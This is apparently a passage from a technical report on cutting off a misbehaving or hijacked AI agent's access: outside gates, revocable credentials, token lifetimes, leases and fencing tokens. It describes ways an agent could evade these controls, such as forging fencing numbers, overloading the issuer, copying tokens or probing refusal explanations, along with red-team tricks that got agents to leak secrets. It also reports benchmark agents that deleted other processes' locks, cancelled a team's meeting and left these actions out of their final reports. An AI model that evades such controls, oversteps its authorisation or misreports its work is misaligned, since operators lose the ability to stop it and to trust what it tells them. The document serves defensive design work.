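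Network rules do not cover actions that pass through shared files, local connections between programs or shared memory. All three routes bypassed the gate until Khan applied further operating-system restrictions, which blocked them all.

Khan's analysis does not require the gate to sit outside the framework. If actions run in parallel and a pause holds up only one of them, the framework can make every consequential action wait, risk letting some action through, or have each action first consult a component that tracks decisions independently of the schedule. Khan puts this component outside the framework so that one gate can serve several frameworks without relying on each developer to fix the fault. But a well-built framework could include the component itself, and that could be enough for an agent that is only out of date or mistaken. If an agent can rewrite the software around it, as Microsoft's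 could, the component has to be out of the agent's reach.

### What an outside check cannot settle

A broker may lack the information it needs to judge a request. Microsoft gives the example of restarting a server or shutting down a virtual machine, which can be routine or disastrous depending on what the machine does and whether the evidence of a fault is current. For now, Microsoft lets the agent read freely, requires human approval for every change, and blocks deletions. It is building a separate guard that would score each action by the operation, its target and the evidence for it, so that low-risk changes could proceed without approval. Microsoft describes this as the least settled part of its design.

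This objection is stronger before the operator decides to exclude A than afterwards. After that decision, the broker must refuse every request from A, so it needs to identify the caller but not interpret the request. It needs to interpret requests again if the operator wants to leave A some access, such as permission to read the ledger but not write to it.

Incomplete coverage is a more serious problem for exclusion. After Microsoft moved its controls outside the agent, it found that an action blocked through one tool was still available through another channel. It also found that an outside tool server could expand what it offered after Microsoft approved it, and that the Model Context Protocol had no way to detect the change. Commercial kill switches have similar limits. MuleSoft's quarantine blocks an agent only at the model proxies where an administrator has set up the policy. TechRadar's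 *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports that CrowdStrike's product stops agents at its gateway first, and later on the machines they run on.

The broker's refusal therefore doesn't prove that A has no other way in, so the payments service and the customer database must each refuse A too.

Refusals can also prevent useful work. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine existing defences against instructions that outsiders had planted in an agent's data. With six of them, few attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed few of its tasks. With the other three, the agent completed many tasks but was nearly as vulnerable as with no defence. According to ETN, Check Point warns that people may start to work around controls that interrupt agents too readily. The operator could not then rely on those controls to exclude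 a misbehaving agent.

### Steering an agent to a safe alternative

Steering means blocking a harmful action and pointing the agent to a permitted way to continue. ETN reports that in Check Point's own experiments, steering prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents completed almost as many tasks as they did with no security controls. Check Point ran the experiments in a research setting, not on a commercial product, and ETN gives no figures.

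Summers and colleagues provide more detailed, independent evidence. Their system stores what the agent reads and the calls it proposes as rows in a database. Before allowing a call, it checks which rows the call's details came from. In one shopping task, a user asks the agent to buy a shirt again, and an advertisement tells the agent to buy another product too. The extra purchase looks valid in isolation, but the system blocks it because the product number came from the advertisement and not from the user's order history. The system then sends the agent the rule that the call broke, an explanation and the records it may use instead. A similar rule for A could require every refund to match a customer account and an earlier payment from it.

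To find out how much the explanation contributed, they compared three responses to a blocked call on one benchmark with one open model, Qwen3 235B.

| Response to a blocked call | Successful attacks | Task success compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole run | About 0 per cent | Down 36.2 per cent |
| Give a generic refusal and let the agent continue | About 0 per cent | Down 10.5 per cent |
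| Explain the failed rule and point to permitted records | About 0 per cent | Up 6.5 per cent |

The block prevented the attacks in all three cases, and the explanation affected only how much useful work the agents still completed. This kind of steering fits the argument for an outside check, because an agent that ignored the explanation would still have been unable to carry out the blocked action.

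Its success depends on the quality of the rules. A language model wrote most of them from a few examples, and the researchers checked them by hand. On another benchmark, overly strict rules made one of the five models complete fewer tasks than it had without them. Some rules also used a model to judge the meaning of a text, which brings back the uncertainty that fixed checks avoid. Averaged over the models, attack success rates on four benchmarks fell from 30–74 per cent to 0.2–14 per cent. The benchmarks mostly tested single calls, but harm can also build up over many permitted actions.

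Other steering systems rely on a model for the main decision. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes one in which a smaller model reviews the agent's plan before any tool runs and sends back advice for revising it. Each review adds time, and any revision adds more. The system's developers leave open how well the reviewing model would handle new kinds of attack.

Steering suits an agent that has made a mistake better than one that the operator has decided to exclude. A precise explanation of why a refund failed could help a deceptive agent find a request that the rules allow. Summers and colleagues tested agents exposed to planted instructions, but not agents that were themselves searching for gaps in the rules. If the operator suspects that A is doing this, a bare refusal reveals less, though some work will be lost.

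### What is left for the agent to do

A refusal can also interrupt a process partway through. Khan gives the example of a card payment in which one step reserves the money and a later step collects it. If the gate allows the reservation but refuses the collection, the customer's money stays reserved until somebody releases it.

A may be the only source of information about some of this unfinished work. The payments service records each request it receives, but not the refunds A was about to send or why A chose those accounts. The ledger might contain the first of two matching entries with no sign that a second should follow. This is the best argument for involving the agent in its own shutdown, and it is why cooperative cancellation remains useful between parties that trust each other.

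A doesn't necessarily need to keep its access while it explains. If A's process can safely keep running with every outgoing route closed, its record of the task is still available for questioning. A can suggest a correction, such as a missing ledger entry, but a person or another program decides whether to make it and uses separate credentials to do so.

If A never answers, the clean-up takes longer, but A still has no access. If A is hijacked, its suggestions may come from the attacker, so the operator should not pass them as instructions to agent B, which can still write to the ledger.

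## Issuing credentials that can be withdrawn from one agent

The payments service can refuse A's next refund request only if it can distinguish A from its other callers and receives notice in time that A has been excluded. Both depend on the credential A obtained at 00:45, before anything had gone wrong. By 01:00, the operator can revoke that credential only with tools the company has already built.

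### A separate identity for each agent

Suppose the company had given A and B one shared key for the ledger and the payments service, and at 01:03 the operator decided to cut A off. The payments log identifies requests only by key, so it would not show which agent sent the refunds. Revoking the key would stop the refunds, but it would also stop B from closing the month's accounts. The operator could give B a new key before revoking the old one, but A could keep sending refunds until B had switched over. If both agents read their key from the same configuration file, A would get the new key too.

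If each agent has its own identity, the operator can suspend one while the others keep running, and the logs show which agent sent each request. Each copy of an agent also needs its own identity. Otherwise, if an attacker hijacks one copy, the operator has to stop the healthy ones too. Surapani and colleagues want each identity record to name the running instance, the person or process that authorized it, the scope of its task and how long its authority lasts.

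If an agent uses an employee's account, suspending the account also locks out the employee. The practice seems to be common. In *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, describes finding several agents that held individual users' credentials. Anyone authorized on the internal network could use those agents, so a log entry under an employee's name might record somebody else's request.

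An agent's identity should outlast the credentials issued under it. Surapani and colleagues favour a stable identity record with short-lived, narrow credentials. A new agent must prove its identity before it has any credential, so they give it a bootstrap identity that proves only which program is running. The issuer separately grants authority to act, after checking the user, the policy and the proposed request. If A's bootstrap credential could move money, A could still do so after its payment token was revoked.

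Surapani and colleagues warn that a burdensome registration process drives people to create agents outside it. Those agents often run on shared keys or an employee's permissions, the arrangements that registration was meant to replace.

### Tokens that a service checks alone

Many services use OAuth 2.0, a family of standards that lets a program act on someone's behalf. An issuer, which the standards call an authorization server, gives the program an access token to present to services. It may also provide a refresh token, which the program can send back to get new access tokens.

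An access token can be self-contained, meaning that the issuer writes the caller's identity, permissions and expiry time into the token and signs it. When A presents the token, the payments service verifies the signature with the issuer's public key and reads the contents to decide whether to allow the request. The service does not contact the issuer, so the check is fast and works even when the issuer is down. For the same reason, changes at the issuer do not affect a token already in use.

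Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on a security-research blog, describes a delay in cutting off access in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system. An administrator who suspects an attack can disable an account and revoke its refresh tokens, but an ordinary access token that the attacker already holds can keep working for up to 90 minutes.

One remedy is a list of revoked tokens that services download at intervals. A draft standard for such a list expired without being adopted, according to Insinuator. A company could still build one for its own services, but a revoked token would keep working at each service until that service next downloads the list.

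### Revoking a token by name and checking it on each use

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request for withdrawing a token. The program that holds the token identifies itself and sends the token to the issuer, which checks that it gave the token to that program and then invalidates it. This suits a program that gives up its access when a user logs out or uninstalls it. A misbehaving agent may never send the request, and an operator sending it in the agent's place would need both the agent's token and its login details. Issuers may also invalidate tokens on their own initiative, but the standard does not define how an operator would ask them to.

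*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for a security tool to ask the issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login before issuing more. The proposal is a draft, and its February version was due to expire on 29 August 2026. Because the request covers every token the user holds, it would suit withdrawing access from one agent only if that agent had its own identity.

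The issuer answers the 2013 request with the same success code whether it has just revoked the token or the token was already invalid, because either way the caller's aim has been met. A mistyped token could therefore produce the same reply as a real revocation. The standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If an issuer doesn't support revoking access tokens, the operator can stop A from renewing its access, but A can still use the access token it has.

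When someone revokes a token, only the issuer learns of it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised a way for a service to check a token's status. When an agent presents its token, the service sends it to the issuer, which replies whether the token is active. The issuer must first make every check that applies, including whether the token has expired, whether anyone has revoked it and whether this service may accept it. The token can be a random string with no meaning outside the issuer's records.

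A service may store the issuer's answer to save lookups, but if the answer includes the token's expiry time, the service must not use it after that. A stored answer delays revocation, as with the customer database's stored permission. Richer suggests that highly sensitive systems can skip storing answers and accept the extra load. Some issuers don't offer this check. Insinuator reports that Entra ID supports neither introspection nor the 2013 revocation request, and that Microsoft considers an extra round trip for every call too expensive at its scale.

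### Short-lived credentials and heartbeats

An issuer can also limit the damage by making tokens expire quickly. If A's payment token lasted five minutes, A would have to keep requesting new ones, which the issuer could refuse once the operator suspended A.

A heartbeat is a regular signal that keeps access active. The signal must come from something agent A does not control, in this case a monitoring program that approves each renewal. If the operator stops that program, or it crashes, A's access expires without further action. Leases on shared resources also expire unless they are renewed.

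Renewal has to happen well before expiry, or one lost message would stop a healthy agent. With a five-minute token renewed every two minutes, the agent still has three minutes left if the issuer fails just before a renewal, so it can keep working through any outage shorter than that. But if the operator suspends the agent just after a renewal, it keeps access for five minutes.

If a token lasts *T* minutes and is renewed every *h* minutes, an agent is guaranteed to keep its access through a renewal outage of up to *T* − *h* minutes, but it may also keep its access for up to *T* minutes after suspension. The guaranteed outage tolerance is therefore always shorter than the longest possible access after suspension. No choice of *T* and *h* avoids this, because the service applies the same expiry rule whether a fault prevented the renewal or the issuer refused it.

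### A broker that holds the secret

All of these designs leave a token within A's reach, where it can leak. NVIDIA's red team tested several agents over six months and found tokens in code repositories, command histories, configuration files and the settings that programs read when they start. Blocking outgoing network connections did not fully prevent leaks, because the testers got the agent to print its secrets in the chat. They set up ordinary-looking tasks that produced errors, then led the agent to "discover" that its secrets were the cause.

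A broker can avoid this by keeping the secret itself, as in Zhan and colleagues' system. The broker adds the secret to each refund request it allows and returns only the result to A. To cut A off, the operator sets the broker to refuse A's requests. Only requests the broker has already forwarded can still take effect, and nobody has to replace the secret, because A never received it.

Zhou and Zhang describe two systems of this kind. MiniScope passes on an agent's requests during a session without exposing a reusable credential. In SUDP, a custodian holds the credential, and the user approves a standard description of one operation. The custodian then carries out an operation only if it matches that description. If the user had approved a refund of $40 to one account, A could not use that approval to send the money to another.

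However, the payments service receives these requests from the broker, so the shared-key problem returns if the broker uses one secret for every agent. The broker should hold a separate secret for each agent. The broker also becomes a valuable target, because anyone who takes it over can use every secret it holds.

NVIDIA recommends a token broker, which gives out narrow, short-lived tokens on request. If the token goes to the agent itself, the agent can still leak or misuse it until it expires or somebody revokes it.

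### Cutting a single link

Capability systems, an older design, need no list of excluded agents. In these systems, a program can use a resource if and only if it holds an unforgeable reference to that resource. A direct reference is hard to take back, so in his 1974 thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, David Redell proposed giving out a reference to an intermediate object that the owner can later disable.

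In the billing case, A would hold a reference to a small forwarding program, and only the forwarder would hold the reference to the payments service. B would have its own forwarder, and the operator could disable either one. If the operator disabled A's forwarder, A's next request would fail while B's requests continued. Anyone A had given its reference to would also lose access, without the forwarder having to identify the caller.

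The forwarder must also wrap any references it returns in further forwarders. Otherwise, if A uses it to open a database connection and receives a direct reference to that connection, A can keep using the connection after the operator has cut the link. Few web services use capabilities, but a company can approximate the design by giving each agent its own address on a proxy. This works only if the payments service refuses requests that do not come through the proxy.

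### Push signals

With a push signal, the issuer notifies services of a revocation without waiting for them to check. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), usually known as CAEP, defines standard messages for this. They can signal that a session has ended, a credential has changed or a user's risk level has risen, and the profile's definition of a user explicitly includes robotic users. The receiving service decides how to respond. *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (OpenID Foundation, 2026) sets minimum features for three of the messages but does not require every product to support all three.

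Microsoft's version in Entra ID is called continuous access evaluation. When an administrator disables an account, Entra ID notifies the services that support the feature. At the next request, the service matches the token to the notice and refuses it, even though the token has not expired. The client must then go back to Entra ID, which reevaluates whether to issue another token. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns in its documentation of delays of up to 15 minutes.

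Insinuator tested how quickly four Microsoft services refused a token after various events. SharePoint and Teams mostly took between 10 and 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes, even after an administrator had revoked access. Microsoft Graph, the general interface to Microsoft's cloud data, varied from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Insinuator measured each combination of service and event three times, checking every ten seconds, so these figures are only a rough guide to the usual delay.

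A bigger problem is that few services support the feature. Insinuator examined tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found that only 33, or about 4.5 per cent, supported it. Even with those services, the client has to request a token that responds to push signals, so an attacker with a stolen refresh token that is not tied to a particular device can request an ordinary one instead. Ordinary tokens also sometimes stop working before they expire. Fabian Bader, whose earlier tests Insinuator summarises, saw this after administrators deleted or disabled accounts, but he ran only one series of measurements.

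Tokens that respond to push signals can last up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes. Microsoft argues that this does not weaken security, because events now trigger revocation. This is true only for events that the system covers and delivers. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) also doubts that longer lifetimes are always an improvement. Insinuator found the longer lifetime at only seven of the 33 services. An administrator can restore the shorter lifetime by setting how often users must sign in.

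### What current products offer for agents

Push signals are less widely available for software identities than for human ones. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature covers only requests sent to Microsoft Graph and excludes managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft's cloud handles automatically. Developers must also opt in for each application. Insinuator found no public way for outside services to join, so the billing company's own payments service could not receive the signals directly.

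Where the feature applies, an administrator can mark an application's identity as compromised, and Entra ID then revokes its access. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) adds that blocking new sign-ins requires a separate access policy. Without that policy, an agent whose token was revoked could obtain another.

Microsoft is also extending its access policies to dedicated agent identities. According to Entra Diff's *Authenticate Application Id* (2026), a digest of changes to Microsoft's documentation, each agent identity can have owners who manage its configuration, and an owner can be another program. A company should make sure A does not own its own identity. Otherwise, A might be able to interfere with the record the operator uses to suspend it.

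Authorization for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol builds on OAuth 2.1. Zhou and Zhang note that this approach standardises authentication but offers only coarse permissions. How quickly an operator can withdraw access therefore depends on which tokens the issuer provides and how the tool server checks them.

Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* explains that an administrator can revoke either one user's connection or an entire client application with all its connections. A user whose connection is revoked can reconnect by authorizing the application again. If the administrator revokes the whole client, nobody can use it again, and its existing tokens stop working "at the next validation". An operator would need to know how often validation happens to work out the delay. Elastic also warns that removing a user from their company's identity system does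 not revoke that user's connections.

### How long A's payment token keeps working

The residual-access window for one credential is the time during which a service may still accept it after the operator has ordered its revocation. Let *L* be the time left before the credential expires and *R* the time the revocation takes to reach the service. The service accepts the credential only while it is unexpired and the revocation has not arrived, so access ends at whichever limit comes first:

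*W* = min(*L*, *R*)

If the service checks with the issuer, *R* can be as long as the time a revocation takes to reach all the issuer's servers plus the time the service caches an answer. This worst case occurs when a server reports the token as active just before the revocation reaches it, and the service stores that answer for the full caching period.

At 01:03, A's payment token has 42 minutes left. The table assumes that the issuer records the revocation at once on all its servers and gives A no new tokens. It also assumes that A sends a refund every ten seconds.

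| Design | Time left on the token | Time for revocation to reach the service | Longest residual access | Refunds in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, no revocation check | 42 minutes | Never | 42 minutes, until 01:45 | About 252 |
| Five-minute token, no revocation check | Up to 5 minutes | Never | 5 minutes, until 01:08 | About 30 |
| 60-minute token, issuer's answer cached for 30 seconds | 42 minutes | Up to 30 seconds | 30 seconds, until 01:03:30 | About 3 |

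The last two rows show worst-case delays. The average delay is about half as long if revocation comes at a random point between renewals or lookups. This assumes that the token is renewed only on expiry and that the service looks it up again as soon as the stored answer lapses. Other delays can lengthen the worst case. If the issuer's servers take 20 seconds to update one another, the 30-second limit becomes 50 seconds. Services often allow some leeway on expiry times because computers' clocks differ, and a two-minute allowance would extend the five-minute token to seven minutes.

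Combining a short lifetime with a cached check gives better protection than either alone. A five-minute token with a 30-second cache normally stops working within 30 seconds of being revoked, and within five minutes even if the revocation never reaches the service. If a 28-hour token relies on push signals and the signal never arrives, *W* could be as long as 28 hours, though in Insinuator's tests the signals usually arrived within minutes.

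The formula applies only if the service checks the token on every request. Some services check it only when a session opens. Microsoft acknowledges that when several people are editing a document together, a policy change may not remove someone's access until they close the document or the application. A's open database connection could similarly outlast its token. The formula also leaves out work that a service has already accepted, such as the payment due at 02:00.

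### What a shorter window costs

Suppose 100 agents each send the payments service ten requests a second. Checking every request with the issuer takes 1,000 lookups a second and adds a network round trip to each payment. With a 30-second cache, the service makes at most one lookup per token every 30 seconds, or just over three a second in total. If the agents instead use five-minute tokens and renew them every two minutes, the issuer handles less than one renewal a second. In this example, the cache sends the issuer about four times as many requests as the short tokens do, but it cuts the longest time a withdrawn token can keep working from five minutes to 30 seconds.

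Shorter lifetimes also leave less time to recover from faults. Microsoft tried them before adopting push signals and found they made its services less pleasant to use and less reliable without removing the risk. Frequent renewal may disrupt software agents less than people, since nobody has to log in again, but a failed renewal still interrupts an agent's work.

A company also has to decide what a service should do when the issuer is down. If the service fails closed, it refuses every request it can't check, so B can't finish the accounts even though it has done nothing wrong. If it fails open, it accepts those requests, and A may keep sending refunds after the operator has revoked its token. This choice is easy to miss with self-contained tokens, because services keep accepting them during an outage until they expire, including any the operator was trying to revoke.

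An outage may be deliberate. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that a malicious client could flood the issuer's revocation service with requests, and an agent could try the same with other parts of the issuer. If the payments service fails open, A could extend its access by overloading the issuer. If the service fails closed, the same attack would stop A from sending more refunds, but it would also stop B and every other agent. Limiting how many requests each identity can send to the issuer makes the attack harder.

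For payments, failing closed is usually better, because a delayed refund is easier to fix than money sent to a stranger. For low-risk requests, such as reading public exchange rates, a service could keep using the issuer's last response for a short, fixed period. That period adds to the residual-access window. For example, allowing two minutes beyond a 30-second cache raises the longest window to two and a half minutes.

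The payments service can keep its own list of blocked identities so that it doesn't rely entirely on the issuer. If A's token carries an identity that no other agent shares, the payments administrator can block A at 01:03 without stopping B's payments, even if the issuer is down. The list has to survive a restart and reach every server that accepts payments. Otherwise, A could resume making payments through a server without the entry.

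## Reserving shared resources and refusing a former holder

Revoking A's payment token stops its refunds, but A still holds the reservation on the ledger, so B cannot close the month's accounts. A may also have sent ledger entries that have not yet arrived. If the reservation service simply gives the ledger to B, those entries could be recorded among B's.

### Fencing in server clusters

Engineers first met this problem in clusters, groups of servers that share disks and take over one another's work. When a server stops responding, another has to take over its disk, but the first server may only be slow and could start writing again. SCSI, a family of standards for connecting computers to disks, has had commands for reserving and releasing a disk since at least 1985. Later versions added persistent reservations, in which each server registers a key with the disk and the disk accepts writes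 only from servers whose key is valid. If a server fails, a healthy one can have the disk drop the failed server's key. The disk then refuses the failed server's writes, whatever state that server is in.

Persistent reservations fence a server by denying it access to the resource. A cluster can do the same by switching off the network port that connects the server to the storage. Alternatively, it can disable the server itself, usually by having a power controller cut its electricity. Administrators call this STONITH, for "shoot the other node in the head".

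Disabling the server is simpler to set up, because the same power switch works with any kind of storage. It also stops the server from writing to resources that nobody remembered to list. But it stops all the healthy work on that machine too, and the server may restart and rejoin the cluster with the same fault. Denying the server access to a resource leaves its other work running and keeps it available for inspection. However, each type of resource needs its own mechanism, and the server can still reach any resource that lacks one.

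For an agent, the equivalent of disabling the server is killing the agent's process. This does not recall an entry that A has already sent, so the ledger has to refuse A's entries even if the operator also kills the process.

In a cluster of two servers, either one can reserve the disk when it loses contact with the other, and the server without the reservation shuts itself down once its writes fail. This is reasonable for servers that are faulty but follow the rules. An agent with the same power could lock out another agent that is working properly, so neither agent A nor agent B should be able to block the other's access. The company should give that power only to the operator and the reservation service.

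### What the end of a lease settles

Cary Gray and David Cheriton described leases in a 1989 paper on keeping cached copies of files consistent. A lease ends at a set time unless the holder renews it, so a crashed holder cannot keep a resource forever, as it could with an open-ended reservation. If A crashed while holding a ten-minute lease on the ledger, B could have the ledger within ten minutes without anybody's help.

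But as Jarmak explains, the end of a lease only permits the system to give the work to another worker, without establishing that the previous one is dead. According to Kleppmann, HBase, a widely used database, once had the same fault as the frozen program in his example.

A longer lease makes it less likely that two holders will overlap, but leaves the resource idle for longer after a crash. *FencedLock*, Hazelcast's documentation for its commercial lock service, describes the extreme case of an infinite timeout, where a holder keeps its lock even if it pauses or crashes. Even then, the network can deliver requests from two successive holders to the resource in the wrong order.

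Lease software can also get expiry wrong. *PaxosLease Revisited* (2026) examines a protocol in which several servers vote on who holds a lease. The paper uses a model checker, a program that searches a simplified version of a system for sequences of events that break a rule. The checker found a sequence that ended with two programs holding the lease at once, although no program had paused and every clock was right. The sequence requires both voting servers to crash independently of the programs requesting the lease, and it is not established that the same failure could occur if each machine both voted and requested leases.

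The code also reads the clock twice, which causes a separate error. If the lease runs out between the two readings, a subtraction that should give a negative number wraps round to a very large positive one, and the program activates the expired lease.

### Holder 33 and holder 34

Kleppmann's remedy for the frozen program is to number the leases. The lock service gives each new holder a higher number than the last, and the holder attaches its number to every write:

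1. Program 1 takes the lease on a file and receives the number 33.
2. Program 1 freezes, and its lease runs out.
3. Program 2 takes the lease and receives the number 34.
4. Program 2 writes to the file with the number 34, which the storage service records as the highest it has processed.
5. Program 1 wakes up, still treating the lease as its own, and sends its write with the number 33.
6. The storage service compares 33 with 34 and refuses the write.

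The number is called a fencing token. Program 1 does not have to detect that its lease has ended, and the storage service does not need an accurate clock or the reason the write is late.

One of the method's two requirements is that the numbers never repeat or go backwards, even if the lock service crashes. Kleppmann points out that a counter on one machine is lost if that machine fails, while counters on several machines get out of sync unless the machines run a procedure to agree on each value. Jarmak considers a single durable database enough for a modest number of agents.

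The resource itself must check the number, because a scheduler that checks it before sending out work relies on its own list of active workers, which may be out of date. Jarmak traces the principle to Chubby, a lock service that Google described in 2006. Chubby's lock holders sent a generation number with their requests so that a server could detect a stale lock.

Some lock services don't provide suitable numbers. Redlock, a locking method for the Redis database, gives each holder a random value, so the values don't show which of two holders is newer. Kleppmann therefore advises against using Redlock where a failed lock would damage data. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redlock, published a rebuttal. Kleppmann acknowledged that it made some good points but kept his conclusion.

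Fencing is worth the extra work only for locks that keep data correct, which Kleppmann distinguishes from locks that save effort. If a lock fails and two agents produce the same weekly report, the company pays for the work twice, which doesn't justify fencing. The ledger does justify it, because the accounts may be wrong if two agents both post to it.

### Handing the ledger from A to B

Suppose A's reservation on the ledger is number 33. At 01:03 the operator ends it, and the reservation service gives B reservation number 34. B starts by reading the ledger and won't post anything until 01:05. At 01:04 an entry that A sent earlier arrives with the number 33.

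If the ledger follows only the six steps above, it accepts A's entry. The highest number it has processed is still 33, because B has not yet written anything. B may then close the accounts using figures it read before A's entry arrived.

The reservation service can prevent this by telling the ledger to refuse any number below 34, and giving B its reservation only after the ledger confirms the change. If the ledger doesn't reply, B has to wait. The operator doesn't have to wait for A's lease to run out, because the ledger refuses A as soon as the minimum number it accepts rises.

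The ledger must check the number and post the entry as a single step. Otherwise the minimum could rise to 34 after A's entry passed the check but before the ledger recorded it. The ledger must also keep the minimum through a restart, or it would accept 33 again.

Some resources cannot compare numbers. For a file store, Kleppmann's textbook *Designing Data Intensive Applications* suggests putting the number in the file name. The holder with number 33 then writes to a different file from the holder with number 34, so a late write from 33 cannot change 34's file. Programs that read the files still need a rule for choosing the right one.

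### Budgets with payments still outstanding

A reservation can also cover an amount of money. Suppose A reserved $1,000 for refunds. The payments service has confirmed refunds of $300, but A's request for another $200 timed out. If the operator gives A's remaining budget to another agent, that agent should receive only $500, because the $200 refund may still go through. If the new agent could spend that $200 too, the company could exceed the $1,000 budget.

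*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) sets out this rule formally. Each transfer of control starts a new numbered period, called an epoch, and the number can only rise. The money for a payment stays locked, even after a timeout or a new epoch, until there is evidence of what happened to the payment. If a request from an old epoch arrives late, the authority that controls the budget does not create a new payment. It either rejects the request or repeats the result it has already recorded for that request.

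The paper proves that the same money cannot then pay for both a late action from the old epoch and a new action. The proof covers only operations that pass through the controlling authority, so it would not cover a refund that A sent by another route.

### A holder that invents a higher number

Kleppmann's program 1 sends the number 33 because that is the number it received, but nothing in the scheme stops it from sending 35. Kleppmann acknowledges in the textbook that a node that wanted to subvert the system "could easily do so by sending messages with a fake fencing token". He assumes throughout the book that machines are "unreliable but honest", meaning that they may be slow or out of date, but whatever they send is true to the best of their knowledge.

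This assumption is usually fair for servers that one organisation owns and programs, but it is a poor one for an agent that may be hijacked or deceptive. If A attached the number 1,000,000 to an entry, a ledger that checked only the number would accept the entry and record 1,000,000 as the highest number it had processed. It would then refuse B's entry, which carries the genuine number 34.

The textbook recommends a different approach for web browsers, which the service's operator also does not control. The server decides what each browser may do without trusting the browser. For the ledger, this means A must not be able to choose any value the ledger relies on.

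The reservation service can sign each token with a cryptographic key that A doesn't have. The signature covers the number, the resource and the holder's name, so changing any of them makes the token invalid. A could still copy B's token, for example from a log that both agents can read, so the ledger must also compare the holder named in the token with the identity of the caller. It must get that identity from the login or the broker, because A could write B's name in the request.

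Zhu and colleagues stopped forged task names from getting past *LeaseGuard* by making its next version also compare the principal, the authenticated account the task runs for. They conclude that the link between task and account must come from a source the model cannot write to.

Checking only the caller's identity would not be enough either. Suppose A lost the ledger because of a network fault, later regained it legitimately, and then an entry from its earlier reservation arrived. The entry would pass the check because A is the current holder, even though the entry is out of date. The table assumes that the reservation service has already sent the current holder and number to the ledger.

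| What the ledger checks | A's late entry, after B has taken over | An entry with an invented higher number | An entry with B's copied token | A's old entry, after A has regained the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| The caller's identity | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| A signed number | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| A signed number and the caller's identity | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

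Even the approach in the last row does not protect the ledger from its current holder. Until 01:03, A's false entries carry a valid signature, the right number and A's real identity. Jarmak says that the current number entitles its holder to have a change evaluated, but does not imply that the change is correct. The ledger still needs its ordinary checks, such as whether a refund matches an earlier payment.

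### Agents that take what others have reserved

An agent may also take a resource that it never held. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. In each of its 268 cases, a running task was using a resource such as a port, a file lock, a graphics processor or a meeting room, and an agent received a new task that needed the same resource. The agent had enough privileges to stop the running task but no authorisation to do so. The study covered 30 combinations of 17 models and three coding-agent programs.

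In 44.5 per cent of runs, the agent completed the new task and the running task failed. Across combinations of model and program, the rate ranged from 25.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code to 61.2 per cent for Qwen3.8-Max in the same program. Explicit reservations did not deter the agents. When the running task held a lock or lease, the rate averaged 54.5 per cent, the highest of the five kinds of conflict.

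In one run, the version-control program Git reported that another process held its lock file. The agent wrote "Let me clear the lock file and try again", deleted the lock while the other process was using it, and took over. In another run, an agent needed a room for a client meeting. It cancelled a team's recurring meeting, booked the room and reported only that the booking had succeeded.

The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7 per cent of runs, and in 68.5 per cent of those runs they deliberately interfered with the running task anyway. Adding an instruction to avoid affecting existing work reduced the rate of successful takeovers, but only to 38.2 per cent. In 31.9 per cent of the successful takeovers that the researchers audited, the agent mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it in its final report.

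Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, so these rates are not estimates of how often takeovers happen at work. Each case ran on a single machine, most combinations ran only once, and the agents could use tools without asking for approval. A language model judged whether interference was deliberate, though it was right in 98 per cent of the 50 cases the researchers checked by hand.

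A lock file like Git's protects a resource only from programs that respect the lock, because any program with permission to delete the file can remove it. Similarly, if A could edit the reservation service's records, it could cancel B's reservation and obtain a properly signed token of its own. Agents should be able to request and release their own reservations but have no other access to those records.

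### A broker that records who holds what

*LeaseGuard* responds directly to *ClashBench*, though Zhu and colleagues wrote their own scenarios. Its broker keeps a lease for each protected resource. The lease names the task holding the resource and the account behind it, and includes a test of whether that task is healthy.

When an agent proposes an action, the broker first identifies the resource it would affect, so that the agent can't bypass the lease by using another name for the same file. The broker then checks the current holder's health and classifies the action's effect. It allows harmless actions and may limit those that would use too much capacity. If an action would destroy the holder's work, the broker offers an alternative, such as a different port or a temporary folder, or tells the agent to wait.

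The researchers compared the broker with the instruction to preserve existing work and with three other conditions. The table combines the results for their two models, Qwen3 0.6B and Granite 3.3 2B.

| Condition | Running task displaced without permission | New task completed | New task completed and running task intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.5 per cent | 98.3 per cent | 10.8 per cent |
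| Instruction to preserve existing work | 73.3 per cent | 95.0 per cent | 21.7 per cent |
| Fixed list of forbidden operations | 0 per cent | 10.8 per cent | 10.8 per cent |
| One request at a time for each resource | 87.5 per cent | 98.3 per cent | 10.8 per cent |
| *LeaseGuard* | 0 per cent | 91.7 per cent | 91.7 per cent |

Handling one request at a time made no difference, because it controls the order of requests but not whether a request may displace a running task. A request to stop the running task is just as destructive when it is handled in order. The list of forbidden operations protected every running task but blocked most new ones, because it applied even when nobody was using the resource.

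The broker's alternatives account for much of its advantage over the list. The agents tried an alternative in 81 of the 120 conflict runs and completed the new task in 73 of those. However, the models chose from a fixed set of actions, and each resource had only one holder.

The missed renewal exposed a weakness that the broker's second version did not fix. If a healthy task failed to renew its lease in time, the broker treated the resource as free and let another task destroy the first task's work. Zhu and colleagues suggest more reliable renewal, a grace period for holders that still pass the health test, or a separate supervisor that checks whether the holder is running.

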